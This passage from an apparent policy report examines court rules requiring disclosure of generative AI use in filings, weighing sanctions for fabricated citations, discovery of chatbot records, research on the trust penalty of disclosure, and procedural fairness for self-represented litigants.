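Part of the difference probably comes from where the cases were heard. Tribunals rarely impose serious sanctions, and many people appear before them without lawyers. The article doesn't break down the figures by both forum and representation, but its totals allow a rough check. If all 27 decisions about represented parties, 12 of which led to serious sanctions, came from courts, then the courts' other 47 decisions, all about self-represented people, would include 16 serious sanctions, a rate of 34%. The gap would shrink from 29 percentage points to about 10. Some leniency toward people without lawyers probably remains, but the headline figures may exaggerate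 it.

American evidence is less systematic but points the same way. One small sample is a run of 34 American entries in Charlotin's database, dated November 4 to 14, 2025. Twenty-one involved people without lawyers. Of these, eight list no outcome, ten list a warning, and the only money penalty was $100. The other thirteen involved lawyers, and four of those list something heavier than a warning or an order to explain, including a referral to the bar, a public censure and $28,000 in fines and costs. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 cases in New York's state courts over a year, six involving people without lawyers, and reported that judges were not imposing big fines on non-lawyers.

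DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* cites a Bloomberg Law count of at least 24 self-represented litigants fined since the second half of 2023, a small number compared with the hundreds in the database. For lawyers, Vaquill found 158 American entries with a dollar figure, and the median was $3,000.

Lawyers can also be suspended from practicing law, a penalty that doesn't exist for anyone else. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. A Canadian tribunal suspended a lawyer for repeated dishonesty about her use of AI, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’*.

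Two orders that Canada's Federal Court made sixteen days apart in the summer of 2025 show why individual cases are hard to compare. In one, *Hussein v. Minister of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship* (2025), Associate Judge Catharine Moore dealt with an immigration lawyer who had relied on cases that didn't exist, hadn't declared his use of AI, and admitted it only after several directions from the court. Moore called this an attempt to mislead and wrote that an earlier explanation might have made her "more sympathetic", the law firm McCarthy Tétrault reports. The lawyer had to pay $100 personally. Crampton described the order as a signal to lawyers and said the court would not hesitate to raise the amount or begin contempt proceedings.

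In *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi* (2025), the Federal Court threw out the entire motion record (the documents supporting a request to the court) filed by Munchang Choi, who represented himself, and ordered him to pay his opponent $500. He had cited a case called *Fontaine v Canada* that didn't exist under the reference he gave. Choi said he had mistyped the reference to a real case of the same name, and asked for leniency because of mental health issues. Justice Simon Fothergill didn't believe the explanation, since the real case had nothing to do with Choi's point.

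The two cases are better evidence that judges punish repetition and denial than that they favor lawyers. Choi, who had no lawyer, paid five times as much as the lawyer did and also lost his filing. But in an earlier labor board case he had filed 125 pages citing over 30 legal decisions, of which only two were accurate, and the board had told him about the Federal Court's AI notice. In the new case he admitted using AI and still didn't file a declaration. Fothergill called the removal of the record "a very modest sanction".

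Apologizing helps both lawyers and people who represent themselves. In British Columbia, a self-represented woman who apologized and said she hadn't known AI could invent cases was ordered to pay only a small amount in costs, according to Mondaq, whereas a lawyer in the same court had to pay costs personally. The Fifth Circuit told a lawyer it fined $2,500 that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. A lawyer can get advice on how to word an admission, but a self-represented person has to work out alone that admitting a mistake early is safer than defending it, and fear may lead them to defend it.

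The harshest American penalties against people without lawyers tend to involve misconduct beyond fake citations. In California, lawyers won more than $66,000 in fees against a self-represented plaintiff who kept filing fake citations after apologizing for earlier ones and also filed duplicate motions. Charlotin notes in Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that invented citations are often only one factor in a sanction, and that many of these litigants are "vexatious", meaning they sue repeatedly or abusively.

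A more typical case is Oscar Brownfield, who was suing an Oklahoma school district over the loss of his jobs as a substitute teacher and wrestling coach. The district asked for $7,000 after he cited fictitious cases, but the judge fined him only $500. Before the fine, he had spent $1,800 on a certificate program about AI errors and ethics, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). The fine was still more than the $405 federal filing fee, which many people cannot afford.

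Litigants who cite fake authorities can lose their case without being sanctioned. The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts* describes an appeal in which two self-represented litigants based their main arguments on authorities that didn't exist. The judges imposed no sanction and acknowledged that such litigants lack Westlaw and LexisNexis, but they ruled that the pair had waived every issue and affirmed the decision against them. If we counted only sanctions, this case would look lenient. The litigants might have lost with real citations too.

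### Penalties for silence alone

Nearly everything known about penalties concerns fabricated citations rather than breaches of disclosure rules. Judges can punish fake cases under the ordinary rules on signing court papers, as the judge in *Mata* did, and most Canadian courts and tribunals require no disclosure. The totals in Charlotin's database and the Canadian study are therefore weak evidence of what a person risks by omitting a declaration from an otherwise accurate filing.

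The Federal Court cases combine undeclared AI use with citation failures. Fothergill wrote that undeclared AI use is a serious matter, "particularly" when the document cites authorities that don't exist. Choi had done both, so it's unclear what he would have paid if he had only failed to declare his AI use. Moore likewise relied on both the lawyer's concealment and his failure to check his citations. There appears to be no published count of penalties for a missing disclosure alone.

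If judges almost never punish a missing certificate alone, disclosure rules add little direct risk for careful people, and the penalties fall on those already in trouble for a fake citation. If clerks began to reject uncertified filings routinely, which an order like Berger's would allow, the penalties would reach a much larger group, including people who have never used AI.

### What an honest disclosure can expose

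An opponent who reads a truthful declaration learns that a record of conversations with a chatbot may exist. Employers' lawyers have begun to demand these conversations from self-represented plaintiffs during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant material. The conversations can hurt a plaintiff's case. Schwanda Rountree, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs, told Bloomberg Law that a person's first account of a dispute to a chatbot may differ from the claims in their court papers. A plaintiff may also have asked the chatbot whether her case was weak, which she would not want the other side to read.

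Two federal rulings from February 2026 applied separate doctrines and reached different results on whether such records are protected. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its representative prepares for a lawsuit, so that one side can't take the other's preparation.

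In New York, a man facing securities fraud charges had discussed his defenses with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The judge ruled that he couldn't shield the exchanges, because Claude was not a lawyer and he hadn't used it at his lawyer's direction or for legal advice. In Michigan, a judge held that the work-product doctrine protected the ChatGPT records of a woman suing for employment discrimination, because she was representing herself.

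The Michigan reasoning helps people without lawyers. A self-represented litigant does the preparation that a lawyer would otherwise do, so her notes to a chatbot resemble a lawyer's notes. On this view, she may have more protection than a person who has a lawyer and consults a chatbot on the side. But the two rulings come from trial courts and don't bind other judges, and their facts differ, since one case was criminal and the other civil. Rountree expects more litigation on the question. The protection covers the records themselves but not the underlying facts, and a judge can order a party to hand over some work product if the other side shows a substantial need for it.

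The more detail a declaration must contain, the more it exposes. Berger's short certification gives an opponent little to go on, while Judge Arteaga's detailed one in Pennsylvania would help an opponent decide what to demand. The person most likely to answer fully and frankly reveals the most, and she may not know that she can object to the demand that follows.

Gonzalez's certificate in Texas adds another difficulty because the signer must certify that her use of AI has not disclosed confidential or privileged information to "any unauthorized party". A lawyer's firm may have a contract with an AI company that settles whether the company is authorized, but a woman who typed the story of her firing into a free chatbot, along with her medical history and severance agreement, would have to decide that for herself.

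## Does admitting AI use make people less trusted, or feel less fairly treated?

Readers may trust a litigant less because she truthfully declares that she used AI, even if the judge has no objection to AI and the other side never asks for her chat records. Researchers call this the disclosure penalty, and they have looked for it in emails, news articles, advertisements, creative writing and computer code. No published experiment seems to have tested how judges, court staff or jurors react to a statement about AI use. Any claim about courtrooms is therefore an inference from how other readers behave and from experiments on how legal professionals treat people without lawyers.

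### How large is the penalty?

The best-known evidence is *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments comparing trust in people or firms that disclosed AI use with trust in those that did not. More than 5,000 people took part, and in every experiment they trusted the discloser less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI, investors' trust in a firm fell 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell 20%. The participants whose work was closest to the courts were some legal analysts, who are mentioned in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025).

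Schilke and Reimann also tried softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. Judge Berger's certification in Florida offers much the same assurance of human review, so a litigant can't count on it to keep readers' trust. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, which suggests that readers won't excuse a litigant's AI use just because the court required her to disclose it.

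Trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use. That gives a litigant a reason to disclose it, but a weak one if she expects nobody to find out. If exposure reduced trust in her twice as much as admission, she would still lose less trust on average by staying silent if the chance of exposure were below one half.

Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) adds a smaller experiment. Ninety-four people imagined working in a warehouse whose managing director had fired a coworker by letter. Some saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations (d = 0.46). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw no disclosure would be more trusting about 63% of the time. With so few participants, the true gap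 could plausibly be between about 0.05 and 0.87 standard deviations. People also expect a manager to write a dismissal letter with some care.

The penalty is much smaller when readers rate a text. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed 1,970 people the same human-written health news article. Some copies included a line saying that AI tools had assisted. Readers rated the article's trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and quality, and how likely they were to share it, on seven-point scales. The line lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points.

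Cheong and colleagues also varied the author's photo, name, pronouns and biography to test whether disclosing AI use hurts some writers more than others. Human readers applied about the same penalty to Asian, Black and White authors, and to men, women and non-binary people. This is mildly reassuring, but the overall penalty was so small that a modest difference between groups would be hard to detect. The study left out Hispanic authors because participants in early tests kept misidentifying them, and it did not vary the author's schooling or first language. When two AI models rated the same article, one favored Black authors and the other favored women, but these preferences largely disappeared if the article disclosed AI use. The models' preferences would matter to litigants only if courts used such models to assess filings.

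Readers can lose trust in a writer without rejecting what she wrote. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, surveyed 1,601 Americans and found that the labels did not make the messages less persuasive. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which readers trusted the text equally under either label but thought the writers who had used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. If judges react the same way, a declaration should do little harm to an argument about what a statute means. It could do more harm in a custody dispute or a refugee claim, where the judge has to decide whether to believe the person.

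People also penalize AI use even when they approve of disclosing it. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins gave 547 people an email or social media post and told them that a person, an AI tool or both had written it. Participants thought it important to disclose AI help, yet found the AI-assisted text less trustworthy, less authentic and less useful. The researchers excluded anyone who could not correctly say who had written the text, so the penalty could be smaller where readers overlook the disclosure, as a busy judge might overlook a certificate.

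### Does the penalty fade when everyone uses AI?

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels. The AI label barely changed how competent the author seemed (d = −0.07, which could be chance). Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves.

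Butler and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company where only 41% of engineers had adopted AI. Reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent (d = −0.31). The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (d = −0.46, against −0.02 for those who had). Unlike Cheong and colleagues, Gai and colleagues found that the penalty varied with the engineer's gender, and they warned that mandatory disclosure might harm marginalized groups.

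In the Microsoft study, the disclosure was inside a short description of the code, and the researchers did not check whether each reviewer had noticed it. Reviewers mentioned AI in only 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the AI label. The lack of a penalty may be partly due to reviewers overlooking the label.

Schilke and Reimann's theory would explain why the penalty for disclosure might fade. They propose that readers first see disclosure as a departure from normal practice, and then question whether the writer was committed to the work and sincere about it. Once AI use is ordinary, disclosure may no longer raise those doubts. Their experiment fits this sequence but can't establish it, because they measured these impressions without manipulating them. The penalty for creative writing has been more persistent. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans,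 tested it in 16 experiments with 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024, and Berg called it "sticky" in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. But readers may want a person to have written a poem without caring whether a person wrote a motion to extend a deadline.

If the theory is right, the design of a rule affects the penalty. A Canadian litigant who declares AI use stands out because so few people do. In Berger's court, where everyone signs one certificate or the other, the AI version could become routine. Statements on AI use are already common in parts of academic publishing. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, included one. To its researchers' knowledge, no study had tested whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

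The amount of detail may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, compared no disclosure, a single line and a detailed account. Only the detailed version lowered trust, while both versions led readers to check sources more often. A court would like the single line's effect of more checking without a loss of trust, and Berger's short certification is closer to that line than to the detailed version. But the sample is tiny, and a short statement has a drawback. Readers discount AI-generated text more heavily than AI-edited text, so a woman who used AI only to translate her own account may want the space to explain that.

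### The label a self-represented litigant already carries

Every filing by a person without a lawyer shows that they don't have one, and judges and lawyers respond to that label too. In *Underestimating the unrepresented*, Kroeper, Quintanilla and colleagues (2020) gave civil court judges and, in a separate experiment, lawyers who work as mediators the same family case, changing only whether the litigant had a lawyer. On average, both groups thought the case had less merit when she did not.

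An earlier experiment points to legal training as part of the cause. In *The Signaling Effect of Pro se Status*, Quintanilla, Allen and Hirt showed 157 members of the public, 198 law students and 39 employment discrimination lawyers a sex discrimination claim by a computer programmer who had been passed over for promotion. In the file, she either had a lawyer or represented herself. The law students and lawyers held more negative stereotypes of her when she represented herself, and those stereotypes helped explain why they awarded her smaller settlements. The group of lawyers was small, and two-thirds of them mostly represented defendants.

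In the Microsoft experiment, engineers similarly rated identical code as worse, and its author as less competent, when a label gave the author a junior job title, but they ignored the AI label. A judge may likewise care more that a litigant has no lawyer than that a filing discloses AI use.

Nobody has tested the two labels together in a court case. A declaration could add to the existing discount, or make little difference because the judge already expects less. It could even help, because a polished brief from someone with no legal training invites questions about who wrote it. In a study of research abstracts by Akpinar and colleagues, readers who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text came from, while a disclosure ended the speculation and raised trust, according to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026).

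### What makes a legal process feel fair

Litigants also judge the court. Procedural justice is how fair people find the process behind a decision, as distinct from its result. Research on it began in the 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker used mock disputes to compare a procedure in which each side presented its own evidence with one in which the decision-maker controlled the inquiry. Participants thought the first was fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people want control over how their case is presented, partly because they expect it to produce a fairer result.

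Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in the 1980s that this was only part of the explanation, because people also read a procedure as a sign of whether the authorities regard them as full members of the community. An experiment by Lind and two colleagues supports this view. Students who could comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it found the process fairer than students who could not comment at all, but less fair than students who commented beforehand. Tyler later identified four things that people look for: a chance to tell their side, neutrality, respect, and a decision-maker whose motives they trust.

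Studies of real litigants broadly agree. Lind and colleagues interviewed people in American personal injury suits and found that their satisfaction depended much more on whether the procedure seemed fair than on how much money they had won or how long the case took. A 2005 survey for California's courts found that a sense of fair procedure was the strongest predictor of public confidence in the courts.

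The best evidence on people without lawyers comes mostly from interviews. IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, spoke with 128 self-represented people in family cases in four states. They had to work out a system that wasn't designed for them, and felt disadvantaged or treated with bias, according to the ABA Journal's *Self-represented litigants perceive bias and disadvantage in court process, report finds*. Many judges say they are comfortable with such litigants, but IAALS cautions that this doesn't mean they understand what those litigants think and feel in court. Kroeper and colleagues questioned judges, lawyers and mediators, who predicted that people without lawyers would find the system less fair than people with lawyers would, especially at trial.

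Much of this research is correlational. People who think a court treated them fairly also tend to trust it and accept its decisions, but people who already trusted courts may see the same hearing as fairer. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made this criticism in a 2017 review, mainly of policing research, and found little proof that changing how officials treat people changes whether they obey the law. Field experiments have had mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, drivers had a better opinion of police who followed a respectful script at roadside breath tests, but a similar trial in Scotland lowered drivers' trust. The Scottish result suggests that uniform wording can lower trust even when it is well meant, and the same may be true of certificates, which also use uniform wording.

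### Would a certificate feel fair?

No study has asked litigants how fair an AI certificate seems, so applying the four elements to one is an inference.

AI can give a person more voice by making an otherwise incoherent filing legible, as Williams notes in discussing New York's rules. Having to certify AI use may take some of that voice away. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent said they would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", and another worried about stigma despite being proud of the work. A litigant who feels that way might write a weaker filing alone, hide the AI use or not file. The interviews show that some people feel this way, but nobody has measured how often it keeps someone out of court.

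A person can also file a clearer complaint without being fully heard. In the 1980s the anthropologist William O'Barr and the law professor John Conley recorded hearings in small claims courts, where people usually speak for themselves. The litigants valued telling the story in their own way, but their accounts often left out what the law required, such as a clear explanation of why the other side was responsible. A chatbot can supply the legal structure but leave out the story, so the person gets a more readable complaint in which she may not recognize much of herself. Getting into court also doesn't guarantee a remedy, a distinction Cohen-Sasson draws from earlier research.

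Certificate rules conflict most with a litigant's chance to be heard when they carry penalties. Judge Berger, for example, may strike a filing because a required sentence is missing, which leaves the litigant unheard. The experiment on work targets suggests that even a late chance to explain would make this seem fairer.

The best argument for requiring everyone to sign the same certificate is that it is neutral. If a bank's lawyer and a borrower without a lawyer sign the same words, neither has reason to think that the judge suspects only one of them. A judge who asks about AI only when a litigant has no lawyer gives that litigant an obvious reason to think so. The borrower may still feel that the universal rule is unequal if it takes her a day to comply and the lawyer a minute.

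Treating everyone the same can also produce strange results, as when Judge Moe makes people without lawyers copy out a warning meant for counsel. A lawyer will recognize an oath that mentions criminal prosecution as a formality, but a first-time litigant could easily read it as an accusation and feel disrespected.

People's trust in the judge's motives probably depends on how the court explains the rule. If the court says why it is asking and promises, as Canada's Federal Court does, that an honest answer will not count against the filer, she has more reason to believe the purpose is accuracy. But people asked to design disclosure forms in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) worried about how readers would react and wanted a clear threshold for what to report. One preferred to "keep it high level". That study involved academic work and only 11 designs, but the same caution in court would produce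 vague, unhelpful declarations.

The opposing party also wants to be treated fairly. Someone whose lawyer has spent a day searching for a case that doesn't exist may reasonably think the court lets the other side make things up. A certificate shows that the rules bind both sides, and the opponent can hold the filer to it. It may also calm suspicion about a filing that only looks AI-written, as disclosure did for the research abstracts. But the news readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* checked sources more often after a disclosure. An opponent who does the same will spend more money, and a self-represented litigant who is checked more closely because she was honest is unlikely to find that fair.

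### Would a judge react like a survey respondent?

There are good reasons to expect a smaller penalty in court. A survey respondent usually judges a stranger from one short text, without having to explain the rating. A judge has the whole filing, the other side's reply and often a hearing, and has to base the ruling on law and evidence. If the citations are real and the facts are supported, the judge has better information about the filing's reliability than an AI disclosure could give. In the experiments, the comparison group also had little reason to suspect AI. A judge may suspect it even without a disclosure, as the admissions staff studied by Isley and colleagues often did when reading essays, so a litigant who doesn't disclose AI use may still face suspicion.

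But reading the work doesn't cancel the effect of a label. Judges in the family law experiment gave the same case less merit when the litigant had no lawyer, and engineers who could read every line of the code still marked it down for a junior author. Reviewers' own constant use of AI probably protected writers from the AI label at Microsoft. Judges vary far more in how they treat AI, as Boyko's ban suggests.

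A declaration will probably seldom change a ruling on a point of law. It is more likely to matter when the judge must decide whom to believe, has discretion over a small question such as extra time, or rarely sees declarations. Jurors would seldom see the declaration. For most litigants, the loss of trust that researchers measured in surveys is probably a smaller risk than a false citation. The survey findings could still do harm without affecting any judge, because a litigant who has read that admitting AI use reduces trust may decide not to disclose it.

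## What do the rules achieve, and who pays if there are none?

When a court filing cites a case that a chatbot made up, the opposing party pays a lawyer to look for it, a law clerk looks for it again, and other people with cases before the same judge wait a little longer. Judges who require disclosure hope to prevent some of this. Their critics think the ordinary rules on signing court papers can prevent as much, with less harm to people without lawyers. Neither side has data on how many fabrications the disclosure rules stop.

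### Why judges ask

Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first of the American orders in May 2023. In Bloomberg Law's *Judges Reflect on GenAI Use One Year After ChatGPT's Debut* (2023), he called his power to punish lawyers the "pound of cure" and said he would rather have "the ounce of prevention". *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) reprints his order but argues against such orders. Each party signs Starr's certificate once, on first appearing in the case, which is less work than the certification Judge Berger requires at the end of every filing. Anyone who uses AI must check its text against printed law reports or traditional legal databases, because Starr noticed that his earlier wording would have let people check ChatGPT's work with ChatGPT.

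The prevention argument is strongest for first-time litigants, who may not know that chatbots invent cases. A warning costs them less than a fine.

Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Law360 that lawyers kept pleading ignorance of the risk, so he uses his order to educate them and self-represented litigants. He also hopes a public order will strengthen trust in the courts by showing that judges know about the problem. Judge Gene Pratter in Pennsylvania gave a reason closer to deterrence, saying lawyers should be "putting their own skin in the game". Someone who has signed a statement about checking the citations can't easily blame the software later.

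Judge Stephen Vaden of the U.S. Court of International Trade wanted what he called "a notice regime". Filers who use AI in cases before him must name the program, identify the passages it drafted, and certify that using it did not disclose confidential business information to anyone unauthorized. Any other party may then ask the court for relief based on the disclosure. An opponent who knows which paragraphs came from a chatbot can check those first. By November 2023, more than five months after his order, Vaden had received no notices. He believed lawyers were following the rule, but he would also have received none if they were using AI without saying so, as the near-absence of declarations in Canada suggests many people do.

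The warning is probably less useful to a law firm than to a person without a lawyer. A lawyer answering a brief should read the cases it cites anyway, and will find out if one doesn't exist. Someone representing herself is more likely to take the other side's citations on trust. The warning also becomes less useful as AI use spreads, because once most filings carry a disclosure, readers can no longer use it to decide which ones to check.

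### The case against

Grossman and colleagues argue that the orders duplicate Rule 11. If the threat of sanctions under that rule doesn't deter someone, they write, it is hard to see what a judge's own order would add. Even for people who know Rule 11, the argument depends on that threat working, and the record since 2023 is discouraging. Grossman told Law360 in early 2024 that she expected fake citations to go away as lawyers learned the limits of AI. Liu and colleagues later found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, with the number growing every year, and quote a judge who concluded that lighter sanctions had not deterred lawyers. The existing rules haven't solved the problem, though this doesn't show that disclosure would do better.

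The article's complaint about unclear definitions still applies. It cites an order by Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania that covers any use of AI, so a lawyer who edits a brief with Grammarly might have to declare it. Exempting legal databases, however, can make an order too narrow. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026, whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. An order that exempts Westlaw, as Judge Boyko's and Judge Moe's do in different words, might not have required that person to disclose anything.

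Grossman and colleagues also warn that the orders will discourage people who could use AI to get into court without a lawyer. As an alternative to a single local rule, they suggest a notice on the court's website explaining the risks to self-represented litigants. They see no problem with requiring those litigants to disclose whether they had any help with drafting. That duty would apply only to people without lawyers, and it could cover help as minor as a relative correcting the spelling.

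Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, explains in *Between hype and fear*, an essay for the Thomson Reuters Institute, why she has issued no standing order on AI. She writes that courts dealt with bad citations and overstated arguments long before AI, and that knowing which tool a lawyer used doesn't tell her whether a filing is accurate. A certificate may even make a filing look more careful than it is. She worries more about faked evidence and subtle bias in how AI frames an argument, which a disclosure about a brief doesn't reveal.

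Her other reason is that when courts treat a new tool as suspect, people with money find ways to keep using it while small firms and individual litigants fall behind. Lawyers had also told her that they struggled to keep track of overlapping practice standards, so she and her colleagues had combined theirs into one set, and she didn't want to add another layer. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Bloomberg Law that differences between orders aren't a problem because lawyers are used to them, but someone with only one case hasn't had the chance to get used to them.

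Dominguez Braswell published guidance instead of an order, advising people to check their work, protect confidential information and take responsibility for what they submit. The advice is sound, but a person without a lawyer has to find it, whereas she will eventually come across any certificate she must sign. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, said in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that standing orders "smell like fear" and can discourage people from trying the tools.

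### The Fifth Circuit's proposal

The Fifth Circuit heard most of these arguments when it considered a rule of its own. Its *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3*, posted on November 21, 2023, proposed requiring "counsel and unrepresented filers" to certify either that they had used no generative AI in drafting the document or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy and approved it. The court could have struck the document and sanctioned the signer for a material misrepresentation. Filers would have ticked one of two boxes on a form that already covered word counts and typefaces. The form's signature block read "Attorney for", with no version for people representing themselves.

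The Fifth Circuit took comments until January 4, 2024. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) counted thirteen in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, but the court's compiled file lists seventeen commenters (Fifth Circuit, 2024). None of the seventeen was a legal aid organization or a person identified as litigating without a lawyer. Access to justice came up mostly in passing. Shelby Shanks, a Houston lawyer, thought having to track AI use would discourage lawyers from using it to improve access. Andrew Gould, also of Houston, wanted narrower wording that would not penalize "lawyers or pro se filers" for responsible use.

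One suggestion would have made the rule harder for some self-represented people. The draft accepted review of the AI's text by any "human", but Alan Goldstein, a California lawyer, thought unrepresented filers should have to review it themselves. A filer who reads little English could not then have asked a bilingual friend to do it.

The Institute for Justice's *Comment in Response to Notice of Proposed Amendment* (2024) compares a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to draft an entire motion with one who writes the motion himself and asks ChatGPT to make one section clearer. Both would tick the same box, so the careful lawyer might fear that judges would confuse him with the careless one. He could give up a useful tool or falsely tick the other box, knowing that nobody was likely to detect such light editing. Neither choice makes a false citation less likely. The same goes for the woman who has AI translate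 her own account from Spanish. The Institute, a public-interest law firm, preferred no rule, but proposed a narrower one in which filers would certify only that any AI text had been checked, without revealing whether the filing contained any.

David Coale, a Dallas lawyer, warned that disclosure rules could lead to side disputes. In a Tennessee case, one side accused the other of misusing a word processor's double-spacing setting, until the judge told them to find something else to do. Coale argued that a dispute over whether someone "used" AI would be harder to settle, particularly if one side relied on an AI detector. A company can afford such a dispute more easily than a person without a lawyer. Coale's claim that courts and opponents easily spotted the fake cases in recent scandals is weaker, because fake cases that go unnoticed don't cause scandals.

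Carolyn Elefant, a lawyer in Maryland, pointed out that invented citations are older than chatbots. A 1972 Supreme Court opinion describes a prisoner who made up cases such as *Aesop v. Fables* when he ran short of real ones, and other prisoners who then cited them. She wanted lawyers to verify every citation, whatever its source. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas and Grossman proposed a one-sentence provision that also covered people filing without a lawyer and did not mention AI.

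Some commenters thought the proposal too weak. Gary Sasso, the head of the law firm Carlton Fields, called it "almost worse than no policy at all", arguing that checking a chatbot's citations is no substitute for doing the research. Peter Wechsler, a Miami lawyer, supported it.

The court decided on June 10, 2024 not to adopt the proposal "at this time", according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024). In the Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the judges remind "parties and counsel" to check their filings for truthfulness and accuracy, and warn that "I used AI" will not excuse an offense. The notice doesn't mention that chatbots invent cases, so a newcomer would learn little about what to check. It also cites Rule 6(b)(1)(B), part of the rule on bankruptcy appeals. The judges apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which Elrod cites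 and which covers lawyer discipline. That rule doesn't apply to people without lawyers, though they must still sign their papers and the court can penalize them for abusing its process.

Several scholars welcomed the Fifth Circuit's decision. In Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, Daniel Linna of Northwestern University expected it to dissuade other courts from adopting AI rules and urged judges who had issued AI orders to revoke them, but courts have issued many more such orders since.

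In February 2026 Elrod wrote that invented citations were a problem "getting worse—not better". She listed eleven cases in which lawyers had filed them in the lower courts of her circuit. One came from the Northern District of Texas, which has a disclosure rule, though she doesn't say whether it applied to that filing. The increase doesn't prove that the court was wrong to reject a rule of its own, because the national total was growing too. The lawyer whom Elrod's court fined $2,500 didn't mention AI when the judges first demanded an explanation, and might well have given a false answer on a disclosure form too.

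### Who pays for unchecked errors

*Fletcher* shows in unusual detail the work that falls on a court. The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief, then put two rounds of questions to the lawyer. She blamed public case databases, so the judges checked the summaries of her cited cases on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the false quotations. Her fine went to the court's clerk and did not compensate the two companies on the other side.

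Judges sometimes make the person who cited fake authorities pay the opponent. *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*, on the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, reports a 2026 case in which lawyers had to reimburse the other side after citing more than two dozen fake authorities. In a Mississippi case that Elrod mentions, a self-represented man suing Amazon had to pay what the company spent responding to his fake citations. If the person has no money, the opponent bears the cost.

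Checking citations may also become more work even if chatbots make fewer mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that newer versions of ChatGPT put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases. The cases cited by the oldest versions had been cited elsewhere a median of over 500 times, compared with 105 for one of the 2024 versions. An experienced lawyer may recognize a landmark case at once but has to look up an obscure one.

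Nobody appears to have published a reliable average of the hours or dollars spent answering a filing with fabricated citations. Fee awards come closest, but they often cover other misconduct too, as the $66,000 award in California did. National Law Review's *The Insurance Challenge* (2026), written for insurers that pay to defend lawsuits, describes lawyers parsing long complaints, checking citations and attending extra hearings, but gives no dollar figure. Insurers and defense firms have an interest in presenting these costs as high. Much of the work would remain even if every citation were real, because it comes from longer complaints and more lawsuits.

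The article's examples show how one bad filing creates extra steps. One New Jersey judge ordered a self-represented litigant, who had ignored earlier warnings, to supply a PDF of every case cited. Another gave a plaintiff 21 days to say whether she had used AI and why the court should not sanction her.

Insurers' accounts leave out cases where the opponent also has no lawyer. In 68% of Colorado's family cases, neither side had a lawyer. If a father cites an invented case in a custody dispute, the mother has to find that out herself, using the same free databases he has and with as much trouble reading a court opinion. If she has paid no lawyer, an order to reimburse legal fees gives her nothing for her time. She might gain the most from a disclosure, if she knows what to do with it.

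Lawyers can also file fake citations against people who represent themselves. An article that Wechsler sent to the Fifth Circuit links to a 2023 report about a leading eviction firm caught citing fake cases. Tenants facing eviction seldom have lawyers, and many never respond, so nobody will check the citations unless the judge does. Linna told Law360 that judges could use research tools the courts already have to check the citations of people without lawyers. Judges could also check a lawyer's citations when the other side has no lawyer.

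The harm to people waiting for their cases to be heard is harder to measure. Cohen-Sasson concludes that the work of screening new cases is growing faster than courts can absorb, and thinks courts should adapt instead of restricting litigants. He measured filings and outcomes, not judges' hours, so his conclusion about capacity is partly inferred. Shah and Levy's finding that these litigants' cases now generate far more docket entries supports it. Neither study separates delay caused by fabricated citations from delay caused by more people suing.

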